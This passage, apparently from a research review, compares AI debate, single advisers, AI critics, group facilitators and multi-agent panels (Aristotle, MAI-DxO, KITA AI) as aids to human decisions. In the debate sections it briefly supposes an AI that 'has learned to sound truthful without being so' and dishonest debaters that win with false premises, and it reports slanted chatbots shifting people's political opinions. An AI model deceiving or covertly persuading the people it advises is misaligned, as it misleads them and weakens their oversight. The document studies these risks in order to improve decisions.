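| COVID-19, consultancy | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |

Debate did not correct a clearly larger share of mistakes than a single adviser did, but people who heard a debate abandoned far fewer right answers. Sceptics in the COVID-19 study showed no significant difference between the two formats in how they changed their answers.

A single adviser can be better than a debate at correcting a mistake if it disagrees with the person. In the COVID-19 study, participants corrected a wrong answer in 62 of 83 sessions when the adviser argued against it, but in only 17 of 90 when the adviser argued for it. People can't arrange for an adviser to disagree with them only when they are wrong, but a debate at least ensures that they hear an objection.

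Debate was also less effective against firm beliefs. Participants corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had little confidence in (40 or less out of 100), but only 33.3% of those they were very confident in (70 or more).

### An adviser that is usually right

The single advisers in these experiments argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Commercial models are wrong much less often on most questions. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic situation in the first of their two studies. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose each person's questions so that the AI model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Everyone could chat freely with the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

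People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted, but this difference was not significant. The model alone scored 75%. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate.

However, reading both arguments weakened people's trust in a model that was usually right. On average, people who only chatted raised their odds on the model's answer about fivefold, enough to move someone from 50% to 83% confidence. Those who had read both arguments raised their odds about threefold, enough to move the same person to 74%. Their probabilities were also less accurate overall, with an average Brier score about 14% worse.

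Cross-examining the model helped some participants even without a formal debate. They reached the right answer in 72 conversations about questions the model had originally got wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced together useful information from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time.

### How the comparison changes the result

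Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what they compare debate with. In the COVID-19 study, participants ended up right in 84% of sessions in which the single adviser defended the truth and 37% of those in which it defended a falsehood. Because the adviser took each side about half the time, the average was 60%, well below the 70% for debate. An adviser that was right 75% of the time would have given a different result:

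0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.37 = 0.72

By this estimate, a single adviser would match debate if it were right about 70% of the time. The estimate is rough because a model may argue differently for an answer it chose than for one researchers assigned, and because people would follow an adviser more often if they knew it was usually right. Still, it shows how debate can beat one kind of single adviser by 10 points and have no advantage over another.

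In consultancy, a single adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case, to represent a future AI system that has learned to sound truthful without being so. A second adviser that exposes such a system's errors could be very valuable. But someone deciding whether to add a second adviser today needs to compare debate with the best answer that one adviser can give.

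Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used an AI judge to separate the benefit of hearing two sides from the benefit of letting them reply to each other. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two that argued separately for opposite answers, and 65.7% when the two debated. On easier questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Most of the improvement came from hearing a second case. If the same is true of people, a decision-maker could get much of the benefit of a debate by asking one model to make the best case for each answer.

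### Politically slanted assistants

An adviser can also favour one side without having an answer to defend. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of politically slanted or neutral versions of GPT-4o. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more with the task and were less biased in their evaluations than people with a neutral one. The benefits were larger when the assistant's politics opposed their own.

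People nevertheless trusted the slanted assistants less. They underrated how much these assistants helped them and overrated how much the neutral ones did. This gap between perceived and actual performance closed when people used two assistants whose slants lay on either side of their own views. People may have performed better with slanted assistants because a slant makes them think harder, while a neutral tone encourages them to accept what an assistant tells them.

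A slanted assistant can also shift people's opinions towards its own side. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans made political decisions after talking with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which they had. According to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*, 299 people took part, and the slanted chatbots influenced their opinions. Political opinions have no agreed correct answers, so nobody can say whether the chatbots' influence made people's decisions worse. But the result is a reason to prefer two opposed assistants to a single slanted one, especially if the principal may not notice the slant.

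### When the false side is more persuasive

One objection to debate is that the better debater may win with the worse answer. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives reasons to expect either the better or the worse answer to win. An adviser defending a falsehood may have to hide or explain away contradictions that a true explanation doesn't have. But it can also use false premises, bad logic or anything else that persuades, while an honest adviser is limited by the facts.

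The honest side has a much stronger position when it can prove what it says. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that marked genuine quotations from the story. They warn that without this tool, a debater could have invented a story that made its own answer right, and the judge could not have told. In a business decision, contracts, accounts and test results could serve the same purpose as the quotations if the principal can open them.

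When judges get a debate wrong, missed evidence and arguments are more often to blame than rhetoric. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates between people that ended in a wrong verdict and often found several causes for the same error. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a mistaken intuition. Rhetoric and style contributed to only 8%. In a third, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the other debater could respond. Anyone who changes their mind during a debate should therefore hear one more reply before deciding.

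A decision-maker's confidence is only a partial safeguard against mistakes. After debates with verified quotations, the trained judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% sure. At the same level of confidence, the participants recruited by Carro and colleagues were right only 74% of the time.

Debate also can't correct a mistake that both advisers share. In the experiments with assigned sides, the researchers always assigned one side the right answer. In ordinary use, both answers may be wrong, or neither adviser may think of the decisive argument. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and AI models on 195 questions debated in the *New York Times*. In the human essays, 65.3% of the main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% in the AI essays, even though the models came from different companies.

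### Making a settled question look open

Presenting two sides can also create doubt where there should be none. Critics of journalism call this false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as giving opposing views equal credibility when the evidence clearly favours one. It cites research by Barrera and colleagues in which false claims swayed an audience even when accompanied by a fact-check. A debate that gives each side three turns of 100 words has the same weakness, because the format is the same whether the evidence is evenly balanced or overwhelmingly favours one side.

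Recchia and colleagues observed weaker trust, which is what false balance would produce. The COVID-19 study is more reassuring, since people became more accurate after hearing both sides of claims that scientists had already settled. But the claims were difficult, and participants initially misjudged more than a third of them. On easier questions, more people start with the right answer, so hearing both sides can correct fewer mistakes and could mislead more people.

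The table above gives a rough idea of where the balance lies. After debates about COVID-19, people with mainstream beliefs abandoned 13% of their right answers and corrected 43% of their wrong ones. At those rates, someone who starts out right 76% of the time would lose about as many right answers as they gained:

right answers lost = 0.76 × 0.13 = 0.10

wrong answers corrected = 0.24 × 0.43 = 0.10

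Someone who starts out more accurate than that would do worse after a debate. The real threshold is probably higher, because people are likely to hold right answers more firmly when a question is easy. Even so, debate makes more sense for questions the principal often gets wrong than for routine ones.

The original rules proposed by Irving and colleagues offer some protection against false balance because they let both agents defend the same answer. A principal can do something similar by asking each adviser for its own answer before any debate begins. If the advisers disagree, a debate will show why. If they agree, the principal can still ask one to play devil's advocate, but should remember that this adviser originally agreed with the other.

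## How AI critics bring out errors, hidden assumptions and uncertainty

A critic receives a draft decision, along with the reasoning and figures behind it, and returns a list of findings. Unlike an adviser in a debate, it has no answer to defend. The principal decides which findings to accept and whether any of them changes the decision.

A principal can follow a verdict without understanding it, but to use a finding, they have to work out what it means for the decision. Findings are also easier to check, because each concerns a single point. However, a model asked for problems will usually list some, even if the draft is sound. An empty list doesn't prove the draft is sound either, since the critic may have missed the problems.

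Suppose a furniture maker pays a courier €560,000 a year for deliveries. Its operations, sales and finance managers have drafted a plan to switch to the company's own vans, which would cost €400,000 to buy. They estimate running costs of €360,000 a year, made up of €240,000 for ten drivers and €120,000 for fuel, insurance and repairs. On these figures, the company would save €200,000 a year, and the vans would pay for themselves in two years.

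### Errors

The draft contains a plain mistake. Its appendix lists a driver's cost as €30,000 a year, so ten drivers cost €300,000. The true saving is €140,000 a year, and the vans would take nearly three years to pay for themselves. A critic can find this kind of error by comparing one part of the draft with another.

OpenAI ran the early experiments on whether such critics help people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. People who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. For every ten flaws an unaided person found, an aided person found about 15, of which about ten came directly from the model and only about five were their own. The critic seems to have partly replaced people's own search.

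*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in computer code. Contractors had inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught many more of them than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

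Professional programmers gained less in an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-nine developers reviewed small programs that contained planted problems, starting some reviews from scratch and others from a review by GPT-4. They found a median of 50% of the problems either way. GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of the problems on average, so developers who started from them added few of their own.

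The developers tended to focus on the code that GPT-4 had commented on. In their 24 reviews from scratch, they commented on 484 different lines of code, compared with 371 in the 24 reviews that began with GPT-4's comments. They kept 89% of GPT-4's findings, and the average number of problems reported per review rose from 7.7 to 11.8. But two outside developers rated GPT-4's extra findings as less serious than the planted problems (1.6 compared with 2.2 on a three-point scale). One bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

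In a third condition, the developers received a review that listed every planted problem, and they usually kept all of them in their own reviews. A better critic would therefore have led to better reviews, but it would not have saved time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own, so that it can't narrow their search.

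How much a critic helps depends on what it shows people as well as when. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Ten groups of about 70 people each saw different parts of this work, or none of it. On the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least certain, people who saw only search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. No other form of help significantly raised accuracy on these sentences.

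Seeing only the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, which cancelled the gain. By the same logic, a critic of the van plan should quote the drivers' cost from the appendix next to the wage total and let the managers do the multiplication.

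Quotations no longer improved scores in a later round, by which time practice had made people from the same pool much more accurate on their own. The full output, with verdicts and stated confidence, now made them less accurate than working alone. An AI critic that helps new managers could therefore distract experienced ones.

Having a model help people check its own work is less promising. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave some participants a research plan that GPT-4 had written for verifying its own answers. Overall, these participants did no better than those who searched online without the plan.

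People also have to notice when the AI's assessment is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked outputs from a three-agent panel that rates teaching videos, some of which contained errors planted by the researchers. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. They changed their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong output (21%) as after seeing a correct one (17%).

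Newer critics find more errors than those of 2024, though most tests of them include no human decision. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published AI research that caught 60.0% of 90 planted errors. When it checked 60 unaltered papers, researchers confirmed 263 of its 316 findings, a precision of 83.2%. They considered only 86 of the confirmed errors substantive, so the full list contained about three minor or mistaken findings for every substantive one.

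False alarms are more common in some subjects than others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most AI reviewers raised clearly false objections in fewer than 10% of their comments on unaltered papers. But when leading systems objected to the mathematics, they were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The wage total in the van plan is much simpler than the mathematics in those papers, and a manager can check it in seconds, but may need longer to check a critic's objection to a complicated financial model than the critic took to write it.

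### Hidden assumptions

The van plan also depends on the unstated assumption that the company will keep making about as many deliveries as it does now. If deliveries fell by a quarter, the courier's bill would drop to €420,000, but ten drivers and their vans would still cost nearly that much, so the saving would almost disappear. The plan could therefore fail even if every figure in a corrected draft were accurate.

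AI critics seem worse at noticing what is missing than what is wrong. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and others by deleting parts of it. GPT-5.5, the best single system, caught 71. All the systems together caught 93, while running the same model three times revealed no new errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system's review raised the question of whether they had. Litvak did not count false alarms, and the planted errors may differ from those in ordinary papers.

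Researchers who study organisations have tested two procedures for bringing out assumptions in human groups. In devil's advocacy, one member attacks the group's plan and the others revise it in response. Dialectical inquiry goes further and builds a rival:

1. The group writes down its plan and the assumptions behind it.
2. Some members reverse the main assumptions and design the best plan they can on the opposite ones.
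3. The two sides debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep.
4. The group makes a final plan from those assumptions.

In the example, the reversed assumption would be that deliveries will fall. A sensible plan would then be to stay with the courier and negotiate a lower price, perhaps leasing two vans for the busiest routes. Comparing the two plans leads the managers to ask how likely deliveries are to stay well above three-quarters of their present level, whereas a devil's advocate might only have told them that the vans were risky.

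In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary discussion among business students who were analysing a company's strategy. Groups that used either procedure produced better recommendations and assumptions than groups that talked until they agreed. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the discussion groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision.

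In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found that people who sincerely held a minority view stimulated more and better thinking in their groups than people assigned to play devil's advocate. This was true for all three versions of the devil's advocate role they tested. People may engage less with an objection when they know the speaker doesn't believe it.

This is a problem for AI critics, because a model that objects to a plan has usually been instructed to. An AI adviser that recommended against the vans before anyone assigned it a side is closer to a sincere dissenter, though it is unclear whether people respond to it as they would to a person with real doubts. An AI critic does have one advantage over a human devil's advocate, who risks losing the group's acceptance, as *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points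 out.

Lee and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate in a setting where people have good reason to keep quiet. They formed 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and told participants that the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The seniors' instructions favoured stability, while the junior had reasons to prefer an ambitious choice. Each group discussed one decision without AI and one in which GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages. The decisions concerned an employee's promotion and the choice of a contract partner.

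With the AI, satisfaction with the discussion rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up, although one said the AI had made them consider options the group had overlooked. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions improved, and satisfaction is weak evidence of better decisions.

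One junior questioned whether the AI was worth the effort, saying that if the outcome is the same either way, "it's better to use less energy". A senior found the counterarguments useful at first but increasingly ignored them. Measured workload rose slightly, from 3.93 to 4.12, a difference that chance could explain. The junior's complaint would still apply to the van plan if the managers were going to buy the vans whatever the critic wrote, because its findings would then only take up their time.

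### Facts that only some people know

A critic that reads only the draft can't find facts that are missing from it. The sales manager may know that a retailer accounting for a quarter of deliveries is thinking of collecting its own orders. The finance manager may know that the courier has offered a discount. Neither fact alone would necessarily stop the plan, but together they make the vans look much less attractive. The managers can combine these facts only if both share what they know.

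Psychologists study this situation with the hidden-profile task, in which each member of a group holds part of the information needed to find the best option. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used such a task to test an AI facilitator, which manages the discussion instead of criticising a draft. The 414 participants worked in 138 groups of three to choose among three job candidates.

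Each candidate had ten attributes, such as a publication record, each rated average, good or exceptional. The best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone in a group saw the same four attributes of each candidate, and each member also saw two that no one else did. This made first impressions misleading, because each member's information favoured a different candidate.

GPT-5 followed the discussion without access to the ratings or the right answer. It could summarise what people had said, encourage a quiet member to contribute or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It intervened only when it scored one of these actions above 70 out of 100 for likely helpfulness. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others it wrote to each member privately.

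| Facilitation | Private facts about the best candidate that the group discussed (of six) | Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| Private AI messages | 1.9 | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Shared AI messages | 2.3 | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

Both forms of facilitation led to more correct decisions, but only shared messages significantly increased the number of private facts that groups mentioned about the best candidate. Even then, groups left more than half of those facts unmentioned. Bringing out more facts therefore can't fully explain the better decisions. Groups with private messages spent less of their discussion repeating what everyone knew, and Córdova and colleagues suggest that these groups may have made better use of the facts they had.

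Another explanation is that the AI helped people agree. A group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with AI facilitation sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement on a candidate, and they were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading a third member when two had already chosen correctly, rather than from finding the right candidate. That part of the benefit could be smaller in a company where one manager has the final say.

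The participants were strangers who met once in a text chat. The experiment did not test a human facilitator or a fixed reminder to share private information, so a checklist might have worked just as well. Before discussing the draft van plan, each manager could write down what they know about deliveries that the others may not. An AI facilitator could then ask about anything the discussion left out.

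### Uncertainty

Even after the managers correct the wages and hear about the retailer, they don't know whether it will leave. One sign of uncertainty is an adviser's stated confidence in its own answer. Another is disagreement between advisers, which shows how much the answer depends on which adviser the managers ask.

Suppose the managers ask two advisers how likely the vans are to pay for themselves within four years. If both answer 50%, they agree that the outcome is uncertain. If one answers 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the advisers must differ in their information, assumptions or reasoning. The managers can look for that difference and may find, for example, that only one adviser took the retailer into account.

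Stating a low confidence doesn't reliably make people more cautious. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid results that agreed with the most common verdict. This figure was fairly well calibrated. On the 280 hardest sentences it was never above 62%, but people who saw it beside the verdict still did worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong. People who saw only the verdict also did worse, but that decline was not statistically significant.

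Showing people alternative answers doesn't reliably alert them to a model's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

Other displays make people more cautious without making them better judges of the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on logic questions from a law-school admission test and on the number of beans in a jar. For some participants, they highlighted words the model had given a low probability, using the strongest colour for those below about 37%. On the logic questions, these participants resisted wrong advice more often, but they also seemed to accept less of the right advice. Their overall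 ability to tell right advice from wrong did not significantly improve.

Part of the problem is that the highlighting measures how probable each word is, rather than whether the claim is true. A model may give a word a low probability because several others would express the same idea, and may give every word of a false claim a high one. A plain reminder to verify the advice worked better on the logic questions, but not on the bean task. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice.

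Jain and colleagues found confidence more useful for deciding which sentences people should check. The AI fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When the majority vote of several people replaced its verdict on the 280 sentences it was least certain about, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could also see its quotations. The researchers chose the 62% confidence cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

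The fact-checker's accuracy rates imply that it misjudged about 236 sentences, including about 125 above the cut-off, which no person checked.

A second adviser can flag some of these confident mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model verifies medical claims and another judges them separately. Experts who did not know the second model's conclusions reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted. Of the 11 claims the second model disputed, three (27.3%) were wrong, compared with 2.2% of a random selection. With so few disputed claims, their true error rate is very uncertain, but the gap is large enough to make disputed claims a sensible place to start checking.

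People don't always use disagreement this way. In the Tokyo experiment they followed a divided panel less, and in the used-car test they barely reacted to a conflict. It is more useful to find out what would settle the disagreement. If one adviser expects the vans to pay for themselves and the other doesn't, because they make different assumptions about the retailer, the sales manager can call the retailer before the company buys anything.

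## Panels tested in management, medicine and policy

Most participants in the experiments described so far worked outside their own field, for example by predicting a stranger's income. Researchers have also built multi-agent systems for professional decisions. In management, a randomised trial measured the plans that people produced with such a system. In medicine and policy, published tests mostly evaluate the systems' own output.

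### The Aristotle trial

Aristotle is a multi-agent system for strategic decisions, developed at Bocconi University in Milan. *Beyond Black Boxes*, by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, describes how they built it and tested a smaller version in December 2024. The system teaches a "theory-based" approach to strategy, in which managers set out the chain of causes that should make a venture succeed. For example, better demand forecasts might lead restaurants to order less surplus food, which would reduce waste and raise profits.

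The researchers recruited managers in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed the results of 976. Their average age was 40, and they had four years of managerial experience on average. After a three-minute video about the approach, each wrote a plan for a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They also estimated its probability of success and rated their confidence in the plan. They then revised the plan in one of three conditions:

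- alone
- with GPT-4o in a chat window
- with a three-agent version of Aristotle in an identical chat window

Both AI systems ran on GPT-4o, and participants saw both under the name "Aristotle", so any difference should come from how the systems worked.

In the three-agent version, an "orchestrator" sorted each message. Requests to create or improve a strategy went to a "brainstormer", which built a theory around three to five factors that affect success. All other messages went to a "coach", which explained the method and answered questions. Only one agent replied to each message, and the agents never criticised one another's answers.

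Experts in strategy and entrepreneurship rated every plan without knowing its author's condition or whether it was the first or revised version.

| Average before → after revision | Alone (328 people) | GPT-4o (322) | Three agents (326) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-rated quality (1 to 5) | 2.57 → 2.74 | 2.60 → 3.04 | 2.70 → 2.83 |
| Managers' own estimate of success | 63.2% → 68.4% | 63.8% → 71.5% | 62.8% → 71.7% |
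| Experts' estimate of success | 35.7% → 40.3% | 36.9% → 48.3% | 38.7% → 42.7% |

People who worked alone also improved their plans, so the AI's contribution is the improvement beyond theirs. After adjustment for small differences between the groups, GPT-4o raised quality by 0.26 points compared with working alone (p = 0.006). The three agents had no detectable effect on quality (−0.03), but they raised managers' own estimates of success by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for GPT-4o (p = 0.057).

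Managers were much more optimistic than the experts throughout. With GPT-4o, the gap between their estimates shrank from 27 to 23 percentage points, because the experts' estimates rose more than the managers' did. With the three agents, the gap grew from 24 to 29 points. The experts couldn't know the true chances of success either, but they saw no improvement in the plans that would justify the managers' extra optimism.

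Plans improved by 0.45 points with GPT-4o as a single adviser and by 0.15 with the three agents. Judging by the reported averages and spreads, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 500 trials if the two systems were equally helpful.

Camuffo and colleagues suggest that people let the AI do their thinking for them, but that could have happened with either system. Another possible explanation is that the brainstormer kept people within one framework, while the experts scored novelty, feasibility, environmental benefit and financial value. A well-constructed causal argument would not necessarily score higher on those criteria.

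Some of GPT-4o's benefit may also have come from managers copying its text rather than from better judgment. Across the two AI conditions, 32% of first messages asked the AI to do the whole task.

### Experienced managers and managers with PhDs

The three agents seemed to help some managers more than others. This table compares each AI system with working alone.

| Managers | People | Quality with GPT-4o | Quality with three agents | Own estimate of success with three agents |
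|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more years' managerial experience | 184 | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.42 | +4.0 points (p = 0.067) |
| Less than ten years' managerial experience | 792 | +0.29 | −0.13 (not significant) | +3.3 points |
| PhD | 113 | +0.55 (p = 0.099) | +0.16 (not significant) | +8.4 points |

Camuffo and colleagues conclude that a system has to fit its users. Experienced managers more often asked the agents to evaluate or refine their ideas. Among managers with PhDs, 64% of those who used the agents sent only one message, against 34% of those who used GPT-4o. A manager who checks and reworks an AI's suggestions might well gain more than one who accepts the first reply.

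The evidence for this is thin. Of the 184 experienced managers, only 57 used the three agents, and their gain was barely significant (p = 0.046). The true effect could plausibly range from almost zero to 0.8 points. The agents' apparent advantage over GPT-4o in this group could easily be due to chance.

The difference of 0.55 points between experienced and less experienced managers is somewhat more convincing. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the trial was exploratory, and the researchers examined eight outcomes in several groups, which made a chance finding more likely. They also balanced the three conditions for education but not for managerial experience. Settling the question would require another trial with a much larger number of experienced managers.

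Experienced managers' confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale compared with working alone (p = 0.012), more than the 0.23 points for managers overall. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which describes their gain in quality as "without confidence inflation". Some of the added confidence may have been justified, since their plans had improved. Their self-reported tendency to rely on AI did not rise significantly.

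The result for managers with PhDs is also uncertain, because only 36 of them used the agents. The effect on quality could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to +0.6 points, so they may have gained as much as the experienced managers did. Their estimates of success rose sharply, but their confidence ratings did not.

### Uncertain ratings and a hidden panel

The quality scores depend heavily on individual raters. Two experts divided the plans between them, so only one person scored each version, and how often the two would have agreed is unknown. Sometimes one expert rated the first version of a plan and the other rated the revision. If one was stricter, the plan's score would change even if its quality did not.

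This probably matters little for the overall result, because the experts' shares of the plans shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. The shares shifted less evenly among experienced managers. If one expert was a full point stricter than the other, the uneven shift could raise or lower the agents' 0.42-point gain by about 0.09 points, enough to matter for a result so close to the threshold of significance.

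Two language models also scored the plans, with similar results. Help from GPT-4o raised the plans' quality scores by 0.10 points, while the three agents' effect was not significant (0.04). Experienced managers with the agents again did better than those working alone (0.11). The models seldom gave the same score as the experts, and their agreement was only about 0.1 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But before revision, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.74, which suggests that the models and the experts ranked the plans in a broadly similar order.

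The researchers deliberately made the test difficult for Aristotle by choosing a fairly simple problem, recruiting participants online and using only three of the system's ten agents. The missing agents included one that checks a theory's logic, one that compares rival theories and one that tests assumptions. These are the closest to the AI critics described in the previous section, so the trial provides little evidence about the full system. ION Management Science Lab's *Aristotle*, a web page from the group that built the system, now describes separate agents for defining the problem, developing theories and designing experiments.

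Participants also had no sign that they were using several agents. They couldn't compare opinions, notice a disagreement or discount a unanimous verdict, so the trial tested a division of labour behind one chat window. A visible panel could have better or worse effects. Use was also brief, averaging 2.1 messages among participants who sent any.

### A panel that diagnoses patients

MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, divides a medical diagnosis among several roles. It has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when it has enough evidence to name a disease. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the system, one underlying model plays five doctors with different tasks:

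- The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it as evidence arrives.
- The second chooses up to three tests per round, preferring those that would distinguish between the diagnoses.
- The third argues against the leading diagnosis and points out evidence that doesn't fit it.
- The fourth watches costs, suggests cheaper tests and can veto an expensive one that would add little.
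- The fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

DoNews describes a patient who had suffered for months from falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on possible nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

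The case illustrates what the roles are meant to do, but one case can't show how often they help. The five doctors also share the same medical knowledge, as in any panel built from one model.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced new results on 22 October 2026, alongside a paper in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the test used simulated cases in two groups:

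| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A cheaper configuration of MAI-DxO was right on 81% of the hard cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. These costs come from the simulation, so they don't show what a hospital would save.

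The 2026 test addresses part of an earlier criticism. In 2025 Microsoft reported accuracy of 85.5% for MAI-DxO and 20% for 21 experienced doctors on the hard cases. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the doctors had no access to textbooks or colleagues and were too few to support broad conclusions. In the 2026 test, reference materials raised doctors' accuracy by 14 percentage points but left them 47 points behind MAI-DxO. The doctors still worked individually, though, and a generalist would normally consult a specialist on such a case. The emergency cases are a fairer test in this respect, and MAI-DxO had a large lead there too.

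### From a diagnosis to a doctor's decision

A system that outperforms doctors doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Microsoft's comparison includes doctors alone and the panel alone, which are two of the four conditions of a fair test. It leaves out doctors advised by the panel and doctors advised by one good model.

If doctors and MAI-DxO made unrelated errors on the very hard cases, then out of 100 such cases, both would be right in about 30, only the doctor in 6, only MAI-DxO in 53 and neither in 11.

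With the reliance rates from the earlier 100-case example (an RAIR of 0.5 and an RSR of 0.6), an advised doctor's total would be

30 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.5 × 53 = 60

If the doctor accepts 90% of the system's corrections but keeps only 20% of their own right answers when it is wrong, the total is

30 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.9 × 53 = 79

Both doctors would give far more right answers than the 36 from a doctor working alone, but fewer than MAI-DxO. These reliance rates are only illustrations, because nobody has reported how doctors respond to MAI-DxO's advice.

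In practice, a doctor could also receive advice before reaching a diagnosis. A suggestion to measure vitamin C would be easy to follow and could settle the diagnosis even if the doctor didn't trust the system's reasoning. But early advice could focus the doctor's attention on the wrong disease, just as GPT-4's comments drew programmers' attention to particular lines of code.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare the system's assessments with those that doctors make independently. The comparison will show how the system performs with real patients, but not whether doctors use its advice well.

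There seems to be no published trial from 2025 or 2026 in which clinicians made decisions with and without advice from several AI agents. A useful trial would compare doctors advised by a panel with doctors advised by one strong model, and would count unnecessary tests and missed urgent diseases as well as correct diagnoses.

### Simulated stakeholders in policy

Policy decisions often have no single right answer, because the people they affect want different things. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reports these disagreements instead of reducing them to one recommendation. The researchers designed the system around needs that United Nations stakeholders had expressed to the United Nations University.

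Suppose a city is considering a ban on cars in its centre. KITA AI would work through the proposal in three main steps:

1. An "agent builder" chooses the people whose views it will simulate, such as a shopkeeper, a commuter and a resident with asthma. Each receives a demographic profile and a set of values.
2. A "debate engine" has these agents make proposals and object to one another's arguments. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it counts as conceded if nobody answers it. The program maps the arguments and works out which proposals survive.
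3. A "report engine" assesses the proposals by standards that the user can choose, including several philosophical traditions and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

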